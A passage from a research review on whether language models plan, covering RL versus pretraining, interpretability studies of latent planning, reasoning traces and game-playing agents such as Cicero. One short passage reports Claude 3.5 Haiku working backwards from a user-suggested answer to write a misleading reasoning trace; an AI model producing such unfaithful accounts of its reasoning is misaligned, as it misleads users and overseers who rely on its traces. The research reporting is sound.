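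One objection to this conclusion is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies that also assess the reasoning and draw more favourable conclusions about RL. Lucky answers are less of a problem in planning tests, because a validator checks every action and a 20-step plan is very hard to guess.

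Sampling with a large k also can't distinguish a problem the model will never solve from one it solves once in several thousand attempts. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so it can always produce a correct plan. In practice, it matters more whether the model can find that plan within a reasonable number of attempts. An agent booking a non-refundable flight gets one attempt, so a rise in its success rate from 5% to 60% is a real gain in ability, even if the base model would have found the same itinerary eventually. If the agent can check its plans before acting, the base model's variety becomes more valuable.

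Other replies to Yue and colleagues dispute the finding itself. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. The title refers to a model that can already carry out two operations separately and learns to apply one to the result of the other. This matters for planning because a plan consists of familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. A model that knows every legal move gains a new ability when RL teaches it to chain them, even though none of the moves is new. Sun and colleagues (2025) also found sudden breakthroughs on some problems, but complete failure on others.

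### Teaching at the edge of a model's ability

Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary RL tends to stay within the starting model's range, and they trace this to the groups of sampled answers in GRPO where none is correct. The problems that could extend a model's range produce such groups most often, so the model learns least from them.

Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times. First, they made up to 256 attempts at each training problem and recorded which attempt first gave a correct answer. Next, they picked ten problems that needed slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that seemed slightly too hard to solve in 256, and trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20. Finally, they ran GRPO on a mix of problems with some hard ones and enough that the model could already sometimes solve.

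They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on two years of AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Averaging their pass@256 scores over the three tests gives:

| Starting model | Before | After ordinary RL | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
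| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The results of ordinary RL varied by model, with a rise of 14 points in Qwen3-8B and a fall of 15 in the Llama model, though the near-zero average seems to support Yue and colleagues. The same general method widened one model's range and narrowed another's, which fits neither the general claim that RL only sharpens nor the opposite claim.

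The gain from the curriculum also can't be credited to RL alone, because the stronger model's solutions introduced outside reasoning. The main comparison shows that teaching and RL together can extend what a model can do. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because it doesn't include a model trained to imitate those solutions without the RL that followed.

There is also reason to be cautious about some of the numbers. The DeepSeek model had already learned from the reasoning traces of R1's successor, yet before this training it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have held it back, so part of the improvement could come from adapting to the set-up. The paper also counts 538 problems that the starting models failed to solve in 256 attempts, of which 226 became solvable. For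 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it gives 86 such problems, but the percentages elsewhere in the paper imply 53.

### A chess model with a known history

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, went further in controlling what a model had learned before RL by training language models only on chess. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, and four tokens describe a move: the piece, its starting square, its destination square, and any special feature such as check. A program can also judge each chess move, so the researchers could see where in a solution RL had changed the model's choices.

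They copied the usual stages of training:

1. Pretraining used up to about 52 billion tokens of games that people had played on the website Lichess. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position from the later puzzles.
2. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to write a reasoning trace before moving. Each trace listed several ways the game might continue, written entirely in chess moves, and ended with the best line.
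3. RL used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. The model made a move, the program replied for the opponent, and the model moved again. It earned 1 if every move was the correct one and 0 otherwise.

The pretrained models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion weights. The main RL experiments used four sizes between 20 million and 680 million weights, each starting from several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. The test had 1,480 new puzzles in five bands of difficulty. The models almost never solved puzzles in the hardest band, so the overall scores cover the other four.

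RL raised pass@1 in every run, and longer RL raised it further. Pass@16 rose sharply at first and then slowly in the smallest of the four models, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16 than more RL. These results closely resemble those of Yue and colleagues, but come from models whose whole training history is known.

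The benefit of RL also depended heavily on pretraining. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. For the 20-million-weight model, the estimated score with unlimited RL ranged from 12% to 47%, depending on pretraining. But as the total budget for that model grew, the best share to put into RL rose from 5% to 32%.

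The before-and-after comparison shows that RL caused the higher pass@1, while pretraining largely determined how high it could go. Dividing the credit between the two stages makes little sense when the effect of one depends on the other. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to play strong chess through RL without any human games, but it also had a built-in search procedure. Training a language model by RL from scratch is not yet practical, because a random model would almost never write anything that earns a reward.

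### Which moves did RL change?

If RL only sharpened the model, it would turn each move's earlier probability π₀ into something proportional to

π₀ᵅ, with α greater than 1

With α = 2, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. This sharpening makes the most likely move more likely but never changes the order of the moves. Shen, Li and colleagues tested whether it described RL's effect on a model with 50 million weights, sampling 128 traces per puzzle to estimate each move's probability. RL sharpened the model on average, but after 750 steps a uniform sharpening accounted for only 56% of the variation in the moves' log-probabilities.

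The rest varied with the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which sharpening cannot do. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move in the top three while the correct move stayed outside. These gains and losses partly cancel, which helps to explain how pass@1 could rise while pass@16 hardly changed.

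The longer the puzzle, the more the rescued moves count as a new ability. A single move with a probability of 4% would appear in 16 attempts nearly half the time, so making it more likely only makes an existing solution easier to find. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of getting all of them is 0.0064% per attempt, or about 0.1% in 16 attempts. If RL makes each of these moves likely, the model can solve puzzles that it almost never solved before. This resembles the combining of skills that Yuan and colleagues describe, and it is the most direct evidence here that RL can improve planning by more than sharpening.

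It is less obvious why RL would reinforce wrong moves that earn no reward. The most likely explanation is that habits learned on other puzzles carry over. If taking a piece or giving check often wins, the model may start doing so even in positions where that move loses. Only 30% of the RL puzzles came from the three harder bands, which may have encouraged such habits, so a different mix of puzzles might reduce the problem.

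The traces suggest that RL improved the models' choice between nearby options more than their ability to follow a long line of moves to its end. During RL, they considered more alternatives at each point, and both their own candidate moves and the replies they expected from the opponent became stronger. But they did not look further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

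A similar experiment with a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text found the same link between pretraining and later gains from RL. It measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the other chess results carry over. Chess puzzles have one correct solution and can be checked exactly, and these models are much smaller than commercial ones. Shen, Li and colleagues caution against using the chess figures to predict how ordinary language models behave.

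### How much is a base model missing?

Researchers can also study the effect of later training by testing how little help a base model needs to perform like a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write solutions to mathematics problems while a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, calculated probabilities for every next token. When their probabilities differed sharply, the larger model chose that token and the base model continued from there.

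| Who writes the answer | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Larger model replaces a random 25% of tokens | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Larger model writes the first 25% of tokens | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Larger model replaces about 4%, where they disagree | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Larger model replaces about 13%, where they disagree | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Small model's own reasoning version | 43.4% | 64.1% |
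| Larger model alone | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With help on about 8% of tokens, the base model matched the pass@8 of the reasoning version of the same size. Help on 4% of tokens in the right places improved results more than help on 25% chosen at random. The sharpest disagreements came early in the answer, mostly where the base model was uncertain.

The corrected tokens were often ones that steer a solution. A simple classifier sorted tokens into planning and carrying out a plan. It labelled 33.3% of the corrected tokens as planning, about 17 times the 1.9% share in the base model's answers. In a school problem about goals in a match, the base model answered 42, then 13.5 over and over. With help, it stopped at an ambiguous sentence, checked its meaning, and reached the correct answer, 16.

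This suggests that the base model could already do much of the routine work and mainly needed better choices at a few points, which fits the view that later training brings out and directs abilities from pretraining. However, "planning" has a looser meaning here than in Blocksworld. It includes phrases that start a check or announce an approach, even if the model never compares whole sequences of actions. A small number of tokens can also reflect a lot of knowledge. For example, it may take a grandmaster to find the best moves at the three turning points of a chess game, even though a player who is given them gets help with only three moves.

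The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of size. The helper is about 13 times larger than the base model, and the helped model beat the reasoning version of its own size, so the helper must have supplied more than that version had gained from its later training. A second test avoids the size difference by pairing Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from it. This helper had to choose about 20% of the tokens to recover 91% of the gap in pass@8. However, it had learned its reasoning by imitating answers from R1, which was trained with RL, so even this better-matched test measures the effect of RL only indirectly.

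## Do the models plan internally, or only write text that looks like a plan?

A language model could plan in its written reasoning trace or in the activity inside its network. In the three-block puzzle, it might write in the trace that C has to go to the table first. Or its internal activity might already represent the finished tower while it writes its first move, and influence that move. Researchers call this second kind latent planning. The text alone can't show whether either kind took place, because a trace can contain planning phrases that have no effect on the answer, and a model that writes no trace can still plan.

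### Reading the network and changing it

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for plans in these numbers by probing and intervention.

Probing means training a simple program to recover some fact from a model's activations, such as which word will end the next line. Pochinkov and colleagues, who studied the breaks between paragraphs, use this as their only test of planning. They count a model as planning a paragraph if a program can recover information about it before the model writes it. By that test, their 3-billion-weight model planned its next paragraph better than its whole answer. Outlines decoded at the start of an answer matched its subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even basic details. In a larger model, text generated from activations just before a paragraph break had little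 in common with the next topic, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical. Text generated from activations at the break itself scored 0.48.

A probe can also predict a model's later output when the model needs no plan to produce it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict the later numbers. Probes can also pick up information that the network holds but never uses.

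Intervention is a stricter test. The researcher changes the activations, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output changes. The researcher can delete or strengthen a representation, or use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

The two tests gave different results in an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, that other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The probe had found information about the animal, but that information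 had little effect on which animal the model wrote.

### Claude's rabbit

The best-known intervention comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it completed rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

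The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

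The rest of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending, so the representation of the ending influenced the words before it. If the feature had controlled only the last word, the model would have written "a starving green". Anthropic cautions that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. The experiment also can't show which stage of training produced the ability, because Anthropic examined only the finished model.

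### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on the rabbit experiment. Their definition requires a representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active as soon as the model reads "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" even without that representation.

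They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on sentences where a small word depends on a word that comes after it:

| Start of the sentence | Next word | Word it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | Only the 14-billion model reliably wrote "an" when needed |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | Reliable from 8 billion weights |
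| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |

The paper's threshold of 14 billion weights therefore holds for "a" and "an" but not for every task. In the dog problems, the smaller models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so their mistakes did not come from being unable to work out the answer.

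In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article, and they fed into other features that made "an" more likely. Setting the accountant features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the model had completed correctly. Multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely in sentences it had got wrong, while boosting random features did not help. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models responded similarly, which suggests that they contain an early form of the same mechanism.

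The model evidently goes through an intermediate step to get from the planned word to the right article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the accountant features but held all the others fixed, most of the effect on "an" disappeared. This rules out the simpler explanation that the accountant features promote "an" directly.

This is planning, but only one word ahead. The Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. The largest of the five rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually retrieved the rhyming sound near the end of the second line. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those of a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but no clear backward planning.

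The models showed some signs of planning over short phrases. Boosting features for "night" changed a story's "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts gave coherent text that contained the chosen word and prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with common tasks, and have no single planning mechanism.

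### Where is the rhyme stored?

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights, to see whether they choose a rhyme at the line break as Claude did. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the second line, so all three seemed to plan by the probing standard.

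They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run to the other, either at that word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme:

| Model | Switched after a change at the rhyme word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
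| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored at the line break to choose a rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, control over the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the break. Five attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, account for most of this shift. The other models hold the same information at the break but take the rhyme from the first line when they reach the end of the second, so they have not planned the second line.

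Size alone can't explain the difference, because the largest Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui don't know what does. They used only five pairs of prompts for the patching, but they got the same result for the largest model in each family with a second intervention, which added the average difference in activations between two rhymes. This one covered ten rhyme sounds with 100 prompts each. Gemma therefore meets the condition for forward planning. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so they didn't test whether Gemma, like Claude, prepares the rest of its line.

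### Does latent planning need reinforcement learning?

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 base models, which had not been through RL. The base models did slightly better than the finished models on "a" and "an", but much worse on "is" and "are", where only the finished models became reliable. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because the first task resembles ordinary text, while the second involves arithmetic, which later training emphasises.

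Pretraining alone can therefore produce the behaviour that goes with latent planning. This makes sense, because a model that already expects "accountant" will more accurately predict the "an" before it. The researchers did not look inside the base models, so it is still an assumption that they use the same mechanism.

They also suggest that RL might add to it because the model has to continue from its own text, where a badly chosen "a" or "an" can spoil what follows, but they did not test this. The fixed phrases that Li and colleagues found in RLHF models would fit this idea, but habit could explain them equally well.

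### Noughts and crosses before and after RL

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked directly at what RL changes inside a model. They used GRPO to train three small chat models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) to choose the best move in noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program could work out the best moves in all of them.

After RL, the largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 75.6% of positions, up from 8.0%. It forfeited none of its 154 full games, whereas before RL it had forfeited 121 of 160 by making illegal or unreadable moves. The trained model did almost as well on positions it had not seen in training, so memorising positions can't explain the improvement.

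The researchers then probed the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its reasoning trace. In the scores below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the probe tried to recover | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How far the game has progressed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patterns along a row, column or diagonal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |
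| Whether two boards match when turned or reflected | 0.70 | 0.70 |

RL added no strategic information that the probes could find, but it did change which information was most prominent. In a middle layer, the stage of the game became about eight times more prominent on one statistical measure, though the middle layers did not seem to determine the move. When Nagar and Tan replaced the activations at the answer in layer 25 of 28 with those from a board with one piece in a different place, the model played that other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the change. The same replacement had no effect at layers 13, 17 or 21.

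The model also often played equivalent boards differently. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, it chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. When the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, the model's share of best moves fell from 73% to 44%.

The reasoning traces did contain look-ahead. On this board, O is to move:

```
O O X
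X X .
. O X
```

The model wrote that taking the right-hand square of the middle row would force a win for O, because X would have to block in the centre. It chose that square, and the checking program rated the move optimal. But X already held the centre, and the model also miscounted the pieces. The rating again means little, because O had only two squares to choose from, and whichever it took, X would win by completing a line through the other.

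In another trace, the model described a board with six empty squares as having only one. Its move was again optimal, but four of the six squares would have secured a draw. In a third, more revealing case, the model correctly took the centre, which completed a row and won the game, but in its trace it wrongly attributed the win to a diagonal that held an opposing piece.

Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the models to rely more heavily on cues in the prompt and did not give them new strategic concepts. Their evidence supports the claim about concepts better than the claim about cues. The prompt contains the whole board, so even a perfect planner would rely only on information in the prompt. Their probes also read the activations before the trace began, so they would miss any plan that formed while the model was writing. The study shows that RL can make play much better without a matching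 change in the strategic information that probes can find. But the models were very small, so it doesn't show that the same happens in a leading reasoning model.

### Networks trained only to play

Training a neural network to play a game can teach it to look ahead, even if the network doesn't use language. Ma and Rui, like Pochinkov and colleagues, cite a 2024 study by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program that learns by playing against itself. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network alone, which has to choose its move in a single pass.

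In puzzles where the first move pays off only later, a probe could recover the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity at that later move's destination square also disrupted the first move far more than interfering with most other squares. This result meets both standards of proof.

Leela's network learns partly by imitating moves that its search has found. The Sokoban network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) is a clearer example of what reward alone can do, because it learned by RL to push boxes onto marked squares, with no search program to imitate. The researchers could read its upcoming moves from its internal state and change them by changing that state. The network also learned to pace back and forth in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute before pushing a box.

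Reward can therefore produce internal planning in a network built for a single game. But a language model already has many habits from pretraining that earn some reward without look-ahead. RL may just strengthen those habits, as it seems to have done in noughts and crosses.

### Is a reasoning trace a record of the planning?

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes to test the common assumption that a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. They trained a model with about 380 million weights to imitate the steps of A*, a standard route-finding program that explores the most promising squares first. The number of steps A* takes exactly measures a maze's difficulty.

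The model learned from 500,000 mazes built by one method, and it solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind. It wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that kind, but trace length was unrelated to difficulty on mazes built by a very different method. It solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is more than how hard it is. This fits with Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoning for longer on planning problems with disguised names. But the maze model learned by imitation and never received a reward, so its results are little evidence of how RL shapes a trace. They argue that RL rewards only the final answer and leaves the steps before it unaligned with the problem. Yet GRPO, as described earlier, also reinforces steps that tend to lead to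 correct answers.

There is also good reason to think that the written steps are necessary to the model's reasoning. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and a place to store intermediate results. In the decision-token experiment by Shen, Sheng and colleagues, replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens more than doubled its accuracy. The base model wrote the rest itself, so its later steps must have depended on the text before them.

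A trace can affect the answer and still be a false account of how the model found it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from that answer to produce its steps. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, points out the similarity to the rhyme. In both cases the model settles on an ending and then writes something that leads to it, but in the calculation this latent planning produced a misleading trace.

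The same caution applies when Gemini 3.1 Pro describes solving Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers. Writing out the steps probably helps, because the model would otherwise have to track dozens of blocks without notes. Only an experiment that edits those steps could confirm that the model follows the method it describes.

### LeCun's objection

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 paper that predicting tokens can't give a system what it needs to plan. In his view, planning requires a world model, which tracks the state of the world and predicts how an action would change it, so the system can evaluate possible actions before taking them. He proposed an architecture that predicts abstract internal representations of future states instead of words.

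The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) replies that LeCun confuses a model's output with its internal representations. The main evidence is OthelloGPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Yet a probe can recover the board position from its activations with more than 99% accuracy. This result also passes the stricter test, because changing the represented board changes the moves that the model predicts. Researchers found similar representations in language models trained on chess.

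Besides representing the board, a planner must predict where different moves would lead and use those predictions to choose. In the noughts-and-crosses study, probes could perfectly separate legal boards from impossible ones, yet the model played on the impossible boards as if they were legal. Dubois also cites research in which probes found a rough plan of a model's whole response. Hanna and Ameisen followed that research's method in their animal experiment, where changing the activations rarely produced the other animal.

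Dubois adds the formal argument that a language model is already a world model, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. This is true by definition, but it doesn't answer LeCun, because adding "put B on C" to a text always produces a longer text, whether or not the move is possible. The model still has to learn what happens to the blocks.

Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it, which is a small counterexample to the claim that token predictors can't plan at all. A reasoning trace also lets a model try out moves in writing. Dubois accepts a narrower objection, that current language models can't yet plan by predicting the effects of actions in an internal model of the world and adjusting as they go. Sutton's complaint is similar, and tests that tell the model the rules can't settle it.

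## Can they strategise against other players?

Unlike blocks, which stay where a player puts them, an opponent acts on its own aims, so a plan that beats one opponent may lose to another. This is true even in rock-paper-scissors, which involves almost no planning.

Suppose a player scores 1 point for a win and -1 for a loss, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

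| Choice | Wins | Loses | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Against an opponent who overplays rock, the best response is paper, meaning it earns more than any other strategy. But an opponent who notices that a player always chooses paper can switch to scissors and win every round. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but earns nothing on average from the opponent who overplays rock. If both players choose this way, their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning each is a best response to the other.

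A program can look for an equilibrium through self-play, learning by playing against copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest version may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. If it instead learns to beat the average of all its past versions, that average moves towards playing each move a third of the time. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Science, 2022) that some self-play methods are guaranteed to reach unbeatable play in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

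The guarantee fails when players need to cooperate. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so a program that learned one through self-play would drive on the wrong side of the road in a country that uses the other.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Promises are not binding, but a player usually needs support from others to advance. Meta's researchers had found that a self-play program could be superhuman in two-player versions of the game yet play badly in games with several people, because it had not learned how human allies behave.

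Their answer was Cicero, the system mentioned earlier in which a language model negotiated on the basis of a planner's moves. To choose those moves, the planner first predicted what each player would do. It gave each possible action a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the action after such a conversation, Q(a) is its expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction stays to human habit. Suppose people in some position keep a promise 80% of the time, but breaking it is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of betrayal rises from 20% to about 40%. Meta trained the networks that estimated these values through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play.

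Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

Cicero as a whole passes the test for strategising set out earlier. In one position it offered England a truce. Cicero planned to withdraw when England agreed, and to attack when England replied with hostility. When England tried to get it to abandon two territories, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place.

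The league result is weak evidence that the language model strategised, because RL trained only the planner, in games without conversation. The language model, which had 2.7 billion weights, learned to write messages by imitating human players. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the planned moves spared it most of the work of learning which actions were legal and useful. Experts rated 37% of its messages high quality when it received the planned moves, and 21% when it received neither those nor the state of the board. Cicero also considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

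### Training language models on games

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes an agent with a different division of labour, in which a language model proposes things to say and do and a policy trained by RL chooses among them. In Werewolf, villagers have to identify the werewolves among them through discussion and votes. The agent had the highest win rates in both roles in a tournament against four other kinds of language-model agent, with 100 games for each pairing of five villagers and two werewolves. The RL policy was meant to correct biases in the language model's choices, so, as with Cicero, the result is only weak evidence of how well the language model strategises by itself.

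*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model's own weights. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each side received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one hidden card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fraction b of the time, the chance that a bet comes from the jack is b/(1 + b). Calling is better than folding when b is more than a third, so a good player has to estimate how often this opponent bluffs.

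The opponents shared one set of weights, which created a training problem because some roles are easier than others. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate baseline, or average score, for each role in each game and measured results against it. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth +1 counts as 0.6 above expectation for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning, and its traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

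After training on all three games, the model played them and three new ones against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Game | Base model | After game training | Ordinary chat version, no game training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple negotiation | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
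| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Average win rate | 18.7% | 59.5% | 57.6% |

The skill carried over to games the model had not practised, but much of it may not have been strategic. A player choosing moves at random won 24.5% of games of noughts and crosses and 31.3% of Kuhn poker games, more than the base model did. The base model was probably losing many games through unusable moves, so part of what it learned in training was how to make usable ones. The ordinary chat version could already do that, and the game-trained model beat it by only about two percentage points on average. In negotiation, where understanding the other side should matter most, the chat version was clearly better.

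Win rates also depend heavily on the opponent. A version trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice against Gemini, but only 1.1% against versions trained on the other two games. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%. However, it improved less on other tests than the self-play model did, and they conclude that it had learned to exploit one player's fixed habits. The self-play model won about half its games against its own recent versions throughout training. That shows only that the opponents were well matched, since a model that learned nothing would also have won half.

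The training also improved performance outside games. On eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the average score of a base model with 4 billion weights rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. This suggests that self-play strengthened general problem-solving habits, such as considering cases one by one, which help in games but are not specific to dealing with opponents.

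### Contests between general models

Most people use models that have had no special training for board games. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, began comparing such models in its Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 won the first event, a chess exhibition for eight models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, it was a knockout with at most four games per match, too few to separate players of similar strength. The organisers based their rankings on a larger set of games in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but a later statement by the organisers, quoted by the chess news site Chessdom, says more than 40. The models received the position as text and had no tools or list of legal moves, so the games tested their ability to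 track a board as well as their strategy.

Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena in early 2026. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January, and says they noticed when a player's public claims did not match that player's votes. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* says they led in all the games. Google makes these models and helps run the contest.

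Noticing that a player's votes contradict their words is closer to strategising than finding a good chess move is, because the evidence comes from another player's behaviour. But ranking first among language models doesn't show how well a model would do against specialised programs or skilled people. Specialised programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and they remain the natural standard for comparison in both games.

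In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes his earlier tournament, in which models from three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated versions of this game. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when hostile opponents punished them for it, which suggests a fixed habit more than a response to the other player. Anthropic's models were the most flexible.

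### Promises in repeated games

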